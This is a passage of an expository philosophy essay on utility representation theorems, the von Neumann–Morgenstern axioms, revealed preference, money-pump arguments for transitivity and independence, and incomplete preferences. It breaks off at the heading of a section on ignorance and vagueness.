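# Whether agents need ordered, consistent preferences to be modelled as utility maximisers

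## What it takes to describe an agent as maximising utility

In economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a shopper, a firm, a government or a machine. The standard model treats the agent as maximising utility, which means that the model assigns every option a number and the agent picks an available option with the highest number. Much writing on artificial intelligence uses the same model, both to design systems and to predict how more capable ones will behave. Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that the number only marks where an option stands in the agent's ranking, and that nobody wants utility as a further good on top of health or money. Utility in the modern theory is therefore not something the agent tries to accumulate, like pleasure or profit, though the wording suggests it is.

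An agent's preferences must form a ranking before a utility function can represent them, and some sets of preferences do not form one. For a fixed, finite list of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

### Turning a ranking into numbers

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define completeness and transitivity with an imaginary questionnaire. For each pair of options x and y, the agent ticks "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "I regard them as equally desirable". Option x is "at least as good as" y if the agent ticks the first or third box. Preferences are complete if, for every pair, one of the three answers fits. They are transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. Preferences with both properties form a preference ordering, which may contain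 ties. The questionnaire doesn't measure how strongly the agent feels.

A utility function u represents an agent's preferences if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the agent considers x at least as good as y. Preferences that can be represented this way must be complete and transitive, because for any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c. Conversely, if an agent has complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of options, we can construct a utility function by assigning each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself.

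Take an agent who prefers tea to coffee, is indifferent between coffee and juice, and likes milk least.

| Option | At least as good as | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | tea, coffee, juice, milk | 4 |
| Coffee | coffee, juice, milk | 3 |
| Juice | coffee, juice, milk | 3 |
| Milk | milk | 1 |

When an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can set each option's utility to the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything counted for y, so its utility cannot be lower. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, then x is counted for itself but not for y, so its utility is higher. Completeness ensures that these two cases cover every pair.

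Osborne and Rubinstein prove the result differently. They remove the worst options, then the worst of what remains, and so on, which would give the drinks 3, 2, 2 and 1. These numbers and the table's are both correct, as are 5, −1, −1 and −17, or any others that keep the order. The gap of two between coffee and milk in the table therefore doesn't measure how much the agent dislikes milk.

The agent's preferences might instead form a cycle, with tea preferred to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and milk still last. Each of the first three drinks is at least as good as itself, one rival and milk, so the count gives all three a score of 3, even though the agent has a strict preference between each pair. No other way of assigning numbers would work, because tea's number would have to be larger than coffee's, coffee's larger than juice's, and juice's larger than tea's. A sensible-looking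 rule can produce such a cycle. For example, the agent might prefer whichever of two drinks is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the order is tea, coffee, juice on taste; coffee, juice, tea on price; and juice, tea, coffee on health. Each criterion gives a consistent order, but the majority rule produces a cycle, a result known as the Condorcet paradox.

An unranked pair causes a different problem. Let tea be best and milk worst again, but suppose the agent neither prefers coffee or juice to the other nor is indifferent between them (philosophers call this a preferential gap). Coffee and juice now score 2 each, which wrongly implies that the agent is indifferent. Unequal numbers would wrongly imply a preference, so no pair of numbers can represent the gap. Gaps can also arise for sensible reasons. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a parent who ranks one option above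 another only if it is at least as good for every one of her children. As long as the preferences are transitive, the count still gives a preferred option the higher number, but a higher number no longer proves that the agent has a preference.

### Why infinite sets need more

An option's utility can't be defined as the number of options it beats if it can beat infinitely many. A utility function still exists if the options can be listed as first, second, third and so on for ever. In *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean constructs one by taking the options one at a time and giving each a number that preserves the preference order among those already numbered. A utility function may not exist when the set of options is too large to list, as with all the points in a square.

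The standard example is a lexicographic preference, in which one feature has absolute priority and a second only breaks ties, like the order of letters when sorting words in a dictionary. On a finite set, a utility function can represent such a preference. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a viewer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. If r is the row, counted from the front, and c is the column, counted from the left, the formula 50r − c + 1 represents her preferences, running from 1 for the worst seat to 2,000 for the best.

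If both features instead vary continuously between 0 and 1, the preferences remain complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. Osborne and Rubinstein credit this result to the economist Gérard Debreu, in 1954. If a function u represented them, there would be an interval between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1) for every value x of the first feature, because the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0). Intervals for different values of x could not overlap, because the agent prefers a higher first feature whatever the second one is. Each interval would contain a fraction, so there would be a different fraction for each real number between 0 and 1. This is impossible because one can list all the fractions but, as Georg Cantor proved, not all the real numbers.

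*Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) identifies finance textbooks, including Fama and Miller's, that wrongly claim completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist on infinite sets of this kind.

One way to guarantee a utility function is to also require preferences without sudden jumps, so that a small enough change in either option never overturns a strict preference. Lexicographic preferences break this rule. Hausman gives the example of Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. For her, any gain in efficiency, however small, outweighs any loss of acceleration, but once the gain reaches zero, acceleration alone determines her preference. Debreu proved in 1959 that complete, transitive and jump-free preferences over bundles of goods always have a utility function. Ruling out jumps is somewhat stronger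 than necessary. The necessary and sufficient condition, due to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu, is that there is a countable set of reference options (one whose members can be listed) such that whenever the agent prefers x to y, the agent ranks some reference option no higher than x and no lower than y.

None of this matters for everyday choices among options that anyone could list, but it does matter when options carry probabilities, because probabilities form a continuum.

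### Adding risk

An ordering of outcomes does not settle what to do when outcomes are uncertain. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers leaving home to live on a boat for a year. Suppose the year is worth 200 to her if the boat proves seaworthy and 20 if it does not, while life at home is worth 100 either way. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy, the expected utility of sailing is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should sail. If the 200 is lowered to 150, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the expected utility of sailing falls to 85, so she should stay at home. If utilities represented only the order of her preferences, the choice between 200 and 150 would be arbitrary, and the advice would depend on it.

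John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on game theory, showed how to get meaningful numbers out of preferences. They let the agent rank lotteries as well as outcomes. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In the usual modern statement there are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
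- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B. No outcome is so good or so bad that small enough probabilities of it cannot be traded against something in between.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above zero. Mixing both with the same chance of a third prospect changes nothing.

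Some presentations add a fifth condition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, lists a reduction condition, under which an agent is indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries and a one-stage lottery with the same final chances. This rules out a taste for the suspense of gambling in stages. Where authors define a lottery as a set of final chances, the condition is already built in.

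Continuity and independence are both disputed, though they look mild. Hausman imagines Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow, fatal torture. Continuity commits Arlo to accepting some sufficiently small risk of torture for the chance of getting $100 instead of $10, and Hausman asks whether he would be irrational to refuse. The case for independence rests on examples like a coin toss. If two bets pay the same on tails and the first pays better on heads, choosing the first can do no harm and may do some good. Many people have still rejected the axiom, and Hausman thinks some choices that violate it appear rational.

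According to the theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. It is easy to check that preferences represented by such a function satisfy the axioms. Expected utilities are numbers, so the ranking is complete and transitive. A weighted average changes smoothly with its weights, which gives continuity. The shared term (1 − p)u(C) cancels in any comparison, which gives independence. The converse is surprising because it derives a numerical scale from preferences between lotteries alone.

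A single question is enough to place an outcome on that scale. If the ruined year on the boat has utility 0 and the good year has utility 1, we can ask the agent how probable a seaworthy boat must be for her to be just willing to swap life at home for the gamble. If she answers p, the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so life at home has utility p. Thoma's original figures imply a threshold of 80/180, or about 44%, so she sails at even odds. With 150 in place of 200, the threshold is 80/130, or about 62%, so she stays. Both sets of figures rank the outcomes in the same order, but they imply different choices about the gamble.

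The method also works for outcomes beyond the two fixed points. In an example from the textbook, an agent is indifferent between getting the outcome worth 1 for certain and taking a gamble with an even chance of a still better outcome or the outcome worth 0. The better outcome must then have utility 2. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and changing them does not affect which of two lotteries has the higher expected utility. If an agent would refuse the gamble at every probability short of certainty, no probability p makes the agent indifferent, and continuity fails.

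Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage derived both the agent's utilities and its degrees of belief from its preferences among acts alone. His result requires strong assumptions. For every outcome there has to be an act that produces it whatever happens, and the agent must rank all such acts. Thoma's example is an act that brings her great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Both theorems also assume completeness. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern asking readers to accept "for the moment" an individual whose preferences cover everything.

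### Reading preferences off choices

The observer also has to work out what the agent's preferences are. In the 1930s the economist Paul Samuelson proposed using behaviour instead of inner attitudes. His proposal grew into revealed preference theory, which holds that an agent who chooses x when y is also available reveals that it ranks x at least as high as y.

For an agent's choices to yield an ordering, they must satisfy a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the agent ever chooses x from a menu containing y, x is revealed to be at least as good as y. The axiom then requires that whenever both are on offer and the agent's choices include y, they also include x. Suppose the agent obeys the axiom on every menu of two or three options. The revealed relation is complete because the agent always chooses something from a pair. For transitivity, suppose x is revealed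 to be at least as good as y, and y as z, and the agent is offered all three. If its choices include z, they must include y, and if they include y, they must include x. Its choices therefore include x in every case, so x is revealed to be at least as good as z. The relation is thus an ordering, and the agent behaves as if it were maximising it.

Defining preference by choice makes completeness easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. An agent always does something, even if it only declines to choose, so, as Hausman observes, preferences defined this way are always complete. Someone who agonises between two careers and finally tosses a coin counts as having ranked them.

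Hausman's main objection to defining preference by choice is that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo, finding Juliet apparently dead, takes poison because he doesn't know that he could still elope with her. If choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping. An observer therefore can't infer either preferences or beliefs from behaviour without assuming something about the other. One reply is to describe the options as the agent believes them to be, but then an observer must know the agent's beliefs to know what it chose, so the definition no longer rests on observable behaviour alone. Hausman adds that economists themselves rely on preferences that no choice could reveal. To predict whether Mr Darcy will propose to Elizabeth Bennet, a game theorist needs to know how much he would like her to accept, which is not something he can choose. This seems decisive against choice as a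 definition of preference, though choice can still be evidence of it.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that agents maximise utility can be a description, a prediction or a norm, and evidence for or against one often has no bearing on the others.

To describe an agent as maximising utility is to say that it actually has complete and transitive preferences. Thoma distinguishes two competing views of what the utility numbers add. Realists think utility measures something psychological, such as strength of desire, while constructivists think it is only a convenient summary of preferences. On the constructivist view, an agent who violates the axioms has no utilities. As a description of people, the claim that preferences are complete and transitive is false, at least in its strict form. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons of holiday packages,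 in which only 15% of about 1,300 respondents never violated transitivity.

The weaker, predictive claim is that the agent's choices look as if they came from such an ordering, whatever process produced them. A system can satisfy this claim perfectly without containing a table of values, and consulting one is not enough if the agent keeps misreading it. Economists who accept the model on these terms often treat violations as noise, which is justified only if the violations are unsystematic. The model also predicts less than it first appears to, because the theorems guarantee that some utility function fits an agent who obeys the axioms without identifying that function. To forecast the next choice, an observer has to estimate the function from earlier choices, assume that it has not changed, and describe the options coarsely enough for the same one to come up twice.

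As a norm, the sentence means that agents ought to have preferences of this form. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is useful here because it reduces the puzzling instruction "maximise expected utility" to "obey the axioms", which makes the instruction exactly as well founded as the axioms. The instruction also applies only to combinations of preferences. For example, Hausman's Peter prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots, and this is a fault under the theory only if he also prefers being healthy to being ill.

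If agents don't choose as a norm requires, that does not refute the norm, just as mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. Sometimes this failure is the reason for wanting a norm. Cailloux and Destercke imagine a recruiter who discovers from her records that she has been biased against applicants from one social group, and who now wants a model of her decisions that contradicts the data. Nor does the fact that a rational agent would choose something imply that a particular agent will choose it, unless we also assume that this agent is more or less rational.

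Some of the axioms have a stronger claim to be norms than others. Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some options, and suggests treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies. But he defends transitivity as a requirement of rationality, for two reasons. The first comes from the philosopher John Broome: if a preference involves a judgement that one thing is better than another, then transitivity follows from the logic of "better than", just as it does for "taller than". The second, practical reason is that a trader could repeatedly take money from someone whose preferences run in a circle.

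## The case that inconsistent preferences defeat themselves

The argument about the trader has a forerunner in work on belief. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, measured a person's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. He argued that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is open to a "book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. They will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. They spend £1.20 and collect £1 whatever the weather, because their two degrees of belief add up to more than 100%.

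Money-pump arguments are meant to show that people with cyclic preferences can suffer a loss by their own standards. Telling them that no utility function represents their preferences isn't enough, since they may see no reason to want one.

### The dean's three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson retells it with sums of money in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She will give up $500 for a higher rank, but not $1,000. She therefore prefers the full professorship to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship.

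The dean knows this. For a $20 bribe, he lets her swap the full professorship for an assistant professorship. For another $20 she moves up to associate professor, and for a third $20 she gets the full professorship back. She now holds the contract she started with, is $60 poorer, and would willingly make the same trades again.

Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 example was meant to show exploitation. Its point may have been only that the candidate would regret any choice among the three contracts, since she always prefers one of the others. The standard version, in which the agent is exploited, and the phrase "money pump" both date from 1965.

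The example doesn't settle which job the candidate should want. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction that later applies the argument to advanced AI, uses a cycle of preferences among three pizza toppings. Any of the six ways to rank the toppings without ties would stop the losses. The losses don't have to be money. In a version that Arbital takes from Steve Omohundro, someone prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

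Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up at least a tiny amount to get it. If $20 is too much for the candidate, the dean can ask for a cent. The assumption rules out escaping by refusing on principle to pay for anything.

### An agent that sees the trades coming

The candidate in the dean's office treats each offer as if it were the last. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that she could look ahead to the later offers and refuse. Gustafsson accepts that a convincing money pump has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance, because losing to a better-informed opponent doesn't show that a person is irrational. Knowing the offers in advance is enough to defeat the dean's original scheme.

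To see why, suppose the first two swaps are free and the last costs $20. The candidate can reason backward from the end of the meeting, a method called backward induction. If she reached the third offer, she would be holding the associate contract and would pay $20 for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to the full professorship minus $20, while refusing it leaves her an assistant professor, which she prefers. So she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer would then leave her an assistant professor, which she prefers to the full professorship she already has. She therefore makes one free swap, stops, and pays the dean nothing.

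Wlodek Rabinowicz found a scheme that survives this reasoning, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). The dean still makes three offers, but he now repeats any offer that the candidate turns down. In the last round she will accept whatever he proposes, because each swap is to a contract she prefers. The earlier rounds then work out as follows:

- Suppose she refuses the first offer, so that she still holds the full professorship with two rounds to go. If she accepts when the dean repeats the offer, she will become an assistant professor and then, in the last round, an associate professor. If she refuses again, she will finish as an assistant professor. She prefers to be an associate professor, so that is where refusing the first offer leads.
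- Suppose she accepts the first offer and becomes an assistant professor. If she also accepts the second, she will finish by paying $20 for the full professorship. If she refuses the second, the dean will repeat it and she will finish as an associate professor. She prefers the full professorship, even at a cost of $20.

Her first choice is therefore between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. Although she foresees every step, she makes all three trades and pays $20 for the job she already had.

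Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out a weakness in this scheme. The candidate decides whether to accept the first offer by predicting what she would do after refusing it, but her calculation implies that refusing is a mistake. Someone who has made a mistake has some reason to expect another. Once she doubts that she would choose well later, she no longer knows what refusing would lead to, and the argument for accepting fails.

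Their own version puts the payment first. The dean begins by offering to let the candidate keep the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he offers the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship. The meeting ends when she accepts an offer or refuses the last one. At the last offer, she would take the assistant professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, so she pays. She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

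In this upfront pump, every move that backward induction recommends ends the meeting, so a more careful proof can assume only that the candidate stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, as long as she has made no mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without a mistake. She would then take the assistant professorship, and since she would know this at the second offer, turning down the associate professorship would have been a mistake. So she can't reach the third offer without making a mistake. If she could reach the second offer without a mistake, she would take the associate professorship, and since she would know this at the first offer, refusing the first offer would also be a mistake. The only rational move is therefore to pay at once.

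The dean can also ask for much more than $20, provided the candidate's preferences stay the same when the contract she prefers costs a cent more than the alternative. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long chain of offers that starts with a demand for $1,000,000.02, with each offer a cent cheaper than the one before. The same reasoning leads her to accept the first demand.

One could argue that the $20 is well spent, since she can't make her later self turn down the assistant professorship. Gustafsson agrees that someone with her preferences should pay, but he criticises the preferences themselves. They don't change during the meeting, so the later self she pays to avoid wants exactly what she wants now. This seems to me a good answer for cyclic preferences.

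Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule that would let her keep both her cyclic preferences and her money. Under this rule, she avoids any option that might lead to a result she wouldn't pick from the full list of results. She would never pick the professorship minus $20 when the same professorship is on the list for free, so she refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof that refusing is a mistake still applies to her. He also constructs a money pump with chance events in which paying and refusing both lead to results she wouldn't pick from the full list, so the rule can't require her to refuse.

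### Ties

A cycle of strict preferences is only one way to violate transitivity. Suppose someone cares only about how their coffee tastes. They prefer three lumps of sugar to one, but are indifferent between one and two and between two and three, because they can't taste those differences. The upfront pump doesn't work on them as it stands, because it needs a strict preference at every step.

Gustafsson turns these preferences into a cycle by adding small costs. If any cost is enough to break a tie, the coffee drinker prefers one lump for free to two lumps for a cent, and two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents. But if the better taste of three lumps over one is worth more than two cents to them, they also prefer three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. All three preferences are now strict, so the money pump applies.

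Assuming that any cost breaks a tie already assumes part of transitivity, as Gustafsson acknowledges. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. He replies that indifference that survives a small cost behaves like a preferential gap, for which he has a separate money pump. He also gives a second argument that doesn't need the assumption. He constructs gambles with the tied options as prizes and derives a cycle of strict preferences among the gambles.

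### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices between lotteries. In dollars, the prizes are:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

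Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 and lottery 4 to lottery 3. Lottery 1 makes them rich for certain, and they don't want to risk leaving with nothing. With lotteries 3 and 4, they will probably leave with nothing anyway, so they go for the larger prize.

Each choice seems reasonable, but together they break independence. Lotteries 1 and 2 have the same prize in the last column, as do lotteries 3 and 4, and without that column the two choices are identical. If $0 has utility 0, preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m), so no utility function fits both preferences.

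Gustafsson's simplest money pump against violations of independence follows a design from Peter Hammond in 1988. For the Allais choices, the agent must also prefer $1 million for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, as people who choose lottery 1 for its safety presumably do. Suppose such an agent owns lottery 4, and the organiser runs it in two stages. The agent has an 11% chance of getting through the first stage and then a 10-in-11 chance of winning $5 million, which makes 10% overall. Before the first stage, the organiser offers to run the lottery without interruption for $1. If the agent refuses and then gets through the first stage, the organiser will offer $1 million for certain in place of the second.

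The agent knows that it would accept the million, so refusing to pay the dollar gives it an 11% chance of $1 million, which is lottery 3. It prefers lottery 4 to lottery 3, even after paying a dollar, so it pays. It could have had lottery 4 for free by refusing both offers.

The Allais choices don't strictly commit an agent to a preference between the sure million and the 10-in-11 chance, and an agent without that preference would escape the first pump. Gustafsson's second pump, a variation on an argument by Howard Raiffa, also works against such an agent. The agent starts with a coin toss that gives it lottery 3 on heads and lottery 2 on tails. After the toss, the organiser will offer to swap that lottery for one the agent prefers, 4 in place of 3 or 1 in place of 2, for $2. Before the toss, the organiser offers to cancel the upcoming swap offer for $1.

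The agent would pay for the upgrade on either result. But a coin toss between lotteries 4 and 1 gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and a toss between lotteries 3 and 2 gives the same chances. The agent foresees that unless it cancels, it will spend $2 and be no better off. So it pays $1 to cancel, when it could have turned down every offer and spent nothing.

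### Sticking to the plan

The agent in both stories loses money because it expects to give in later. Edward McClennen argued that it could instead be resolute, which means adopting the best plan at the start and carrying it out, even if it would choose differently without the plan. A resolute owner of lottery 4 refuses to pay the dollar and, if it gets through the first stage, refuses the million, so it loses nothing. Likewise, a resolute candidate says no to the dean three times.

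In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to single actions rather than whole sequences of them. This doesn't fully answer McClennen, whose defence works as long as rationality permits resoluteness. Gustafsson makes the stronger claim that resoluteness doesn't help even as an option, and considers several accounts of what a resolute agent does when the tempting offer arrives.

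An agent with inconsistent preferences might follow a plan it made earlier, even though it now prefers to do something else. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational if that preference already accounts for everything the agent cares about. David Gauthier defended it on the grounds that following the plan still turns out better than never having adopted it. But by the time the agent has to act, it has a third option that it prefers to both of these.

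The agent might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants to accept the offer. Gustafsson counts this as supporting the money-pump argument, since the agent has avoided the loss by giving up the preferences in dispute.

The agent might also make itself unable to accept, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. But this requires an option that the original set of offers didn't include. Even if the agent has that option, using it may have drawbacks, and if they are serious enough, the agent would face its original problem again.

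Lastly, the agent might care about having kept to its plan. It could then prefer "a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million after keeping the plan" to "$1 million after breaking it". Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives the agent no reason to act once the grounds for it are gone, and that the free option the agent passed up earlier is a sunk cost. He admits that this reply restricts what a rational agent may care about, and so goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality.

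All of these replies assume that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about, which McClennen rejects. Thoma finds a related tension in the money-pump argument. The argument uses backward induction, which makes sense if the agent aims at each moment for the prospect it then prefers. It also faults the agent for paying for something it could have kept, which makes sense if the agent aims to do well by its preferences over the prospects open at the start. Thoma sees no single standard that supports both. Gustafsson answers that an agent may be subject to both standards, that they never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser, and that an agent whose preferences force it to violate one of them is irrational. This assumes that both standards are binding, which the resolute chooser disputes.

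Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices themselves. Her theory of risk-weighted utility allows an agent to care about how a gamble spreads its risks as well as about the average, so a 1% chance of getting nothing can count for more when the alternative is a certain million. Gustafsson cites her among those who object that a free outcome was never really available to an agent that can't control its later choices. He replies, as in the dean's case, that the agent's own preferences make that outcome unavailable.

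I find this reply less convincing here than in the dean's case. Nothing changes in the candidate's situation to explain why she goes round in a circle, but the owner of lottery 4 faces quite different risks before and after the first stage. At the start it will probably get nothing whatever it does, and later it can have a million for certain. Someone who thinks it reasonable to care about that difference could regard the dollar as the price of doing so. The coin-toss pump is harder to explain away, because the agent pays a dollar to keep exactly the chances it already had. Its only assumption about risk is that the same chances of slightly smaller prizes are worse, and Buchak accepts a stronger principle.

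### Why continuity is different

Arlo won't risk torture for $100. Gustafsson describes a similar agent, which prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death to get the second bar.

Suppose the agent would still prefer two bars to one if the pair cost it a penny. It also prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. By transitivity, it prefers two bars minus a penny to every such gamble. So if it holds two bars with a one-in-a-million risk of death, it will pay a penny to remove the risk, and it will pay the same penny to remove a risk of one in a trillion or any smaller risk. Gustafsson describes the reverse case, in which an agent pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of something wonderful.

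This behaviour is strange, but it isn't a sure loss. The dean's candidate pays $20 and gets nothing she didn't already have, whereas the agent with the candy bars pays a penny to remove a real risk that it cares about. That risk can be arbitrarily small, but it is never zero. Gustafsson therefore needs another principle, that a rational agent won't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in its chances. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one against paying for what one could keep for free, and calls the result "almost a money-pump argument".

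An agent whose preferences violate one of the axioms may still be safe from a sure loss. Gustafsson describes a rule under which an agent always prefers the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, and looks at the next-worst outcome only to break ties. The rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. He credits Kowalczyk (2020) with the point that no series of trades can lead an agent who follows this rule to a sure loss.

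Gustafsson also allows that an agent for whom one outcome is infinitely better than another may be justified in paying for tiny changes in probability, and he finds the argument compelling only for agents whose preferences contain no infinite differences. This is a large concession, because an infinite difference is the most natural explanation of why someone would violate continuity. An agent like Arlo may spend a great deal to avoid remote dangers, but these arguments don't show that he defeats his own purposes.

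### What the arguments take for granted

In all the pumps that survive the foresight objection, the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. The series need not be likely, or ever occur. Gustafsson assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on which offers an agent happens to meet. Not everyone accepts this assumption. Rabinowicz, who devised the pump with repeated offers, questions in the same work whether exploitability proves irrationality. According to *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi went further, holding that arguments from bad consequences are valid only when they concern a single time, and that arguments from a sequence of choices have no force.

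For the money pump to work, the agent must also choose by backward induction, considering at each point only what it can still bring about. Its preferences must stay the same from the first offer to the last, whatever it has already accepted or refused. An agent that values an outcome differently depending on how it got there isn't facing the choices in the money pump.

Some of the arguments also rely on completeness. Gustafsson defends the axioms in a fixed order, starting with completeness, and uses the earlier ones to establish the later ones:

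| Target | Sure loss? | Axioms assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles of strict preference | Yes | None |
| All violations of transitivity | Yes | Completeness |
| The two Allais choices | Yes | None |
| All violations of independence, in the form the expected-utility theorem needs | Yes | Completeness, transitivity |
| Violations of continuity | No | Completeness, transitivity, independence |

The money pumps against cycles and against the Allais choices would therefore still work if rationality didn't require completeness. But continuity and the full versions of transitivity and independence would lose their support. For example, an agent might prefer one prize to another but have a preferential gap between two lotteries that offer the same chance of each. The theorem doesn't allow this combination, and Gustafsson's only objection to it is that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

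## The case for rational agents who cannot rank everything

Much of the money-pump case for expected utility depends on whether a rational agent can leave two options unranked.

### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. Suppose a collector has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If someone adds an eleventh bill to one pot, she will prefer that pot, so she was indifferent before. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may well leave her still without a preference. If so, she has a gap, because someone who was indifferent between the egg and the album would prefer the egg and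 a dollar to the album.

This small-improvement test gives the distinction between ties and gaps a practical meaning. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all of an expected-utility maximiser's ties as gaps would make it no easier to exploit. He therefore treats insensitivity to some small changes as part of what a gap is.

### Why a rational agent might have gaps

The economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from utility theory in 1962. He called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023). Aumann thought several of the axioms described real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a norm. He asked whether rationality demands a definite comparison between all possible lotteries.

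Gustafsson has an answer to the part of this worry that is about effort. An agent with complete preferences needs only a disposition to rank any two options if it compares them, just as a calculator needs only a method for adding numbers, not a stored sum for every pair.

Some people compare two options carefully and still don't rank them. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) describes someone who could become either a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, but she has no precise rate for trading pay against fulfilment. She knows what counts in favour of each career and still can't rank them, and another dollar of salary wouldn't change that. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity the "mark of incommensurability". On his view, neither career is better, they aren't equally good, and she makes no mistake whichever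 she chooses.

Ruth Chang argues that hard cases like this are comparable after all, but in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and making Michelangelo slightly more creative wouldn't change that, so they aren't equal either. Her argument that they are comparable uses a line of sculptors that starts with a hopeless one and improves in small steps until it reaches Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since neither is more creative and they aren't equal, she concludes that some other relation holds between them. The weak point is the claim about small steps, which resembles the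 claim that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. In the standard model, two options on a par still leave a gap in the ordering, because neither is at least as good as the other.

Isaac Levi, who also rejected arguments from sequences of choices, thought people can be unable to rank options because they are committed to several values that favour different ones and have no grounds for putting one value first. He thought such a person should suspend judgement between the values, as a scientist does between two hypotheses that fit the data, and may have to act before resolving the conflict. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, similarly argues that gaps in preferences arise when a person regards several utility functions as reasonable and those functions rank the options differently.

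### Ignorance and vagueness

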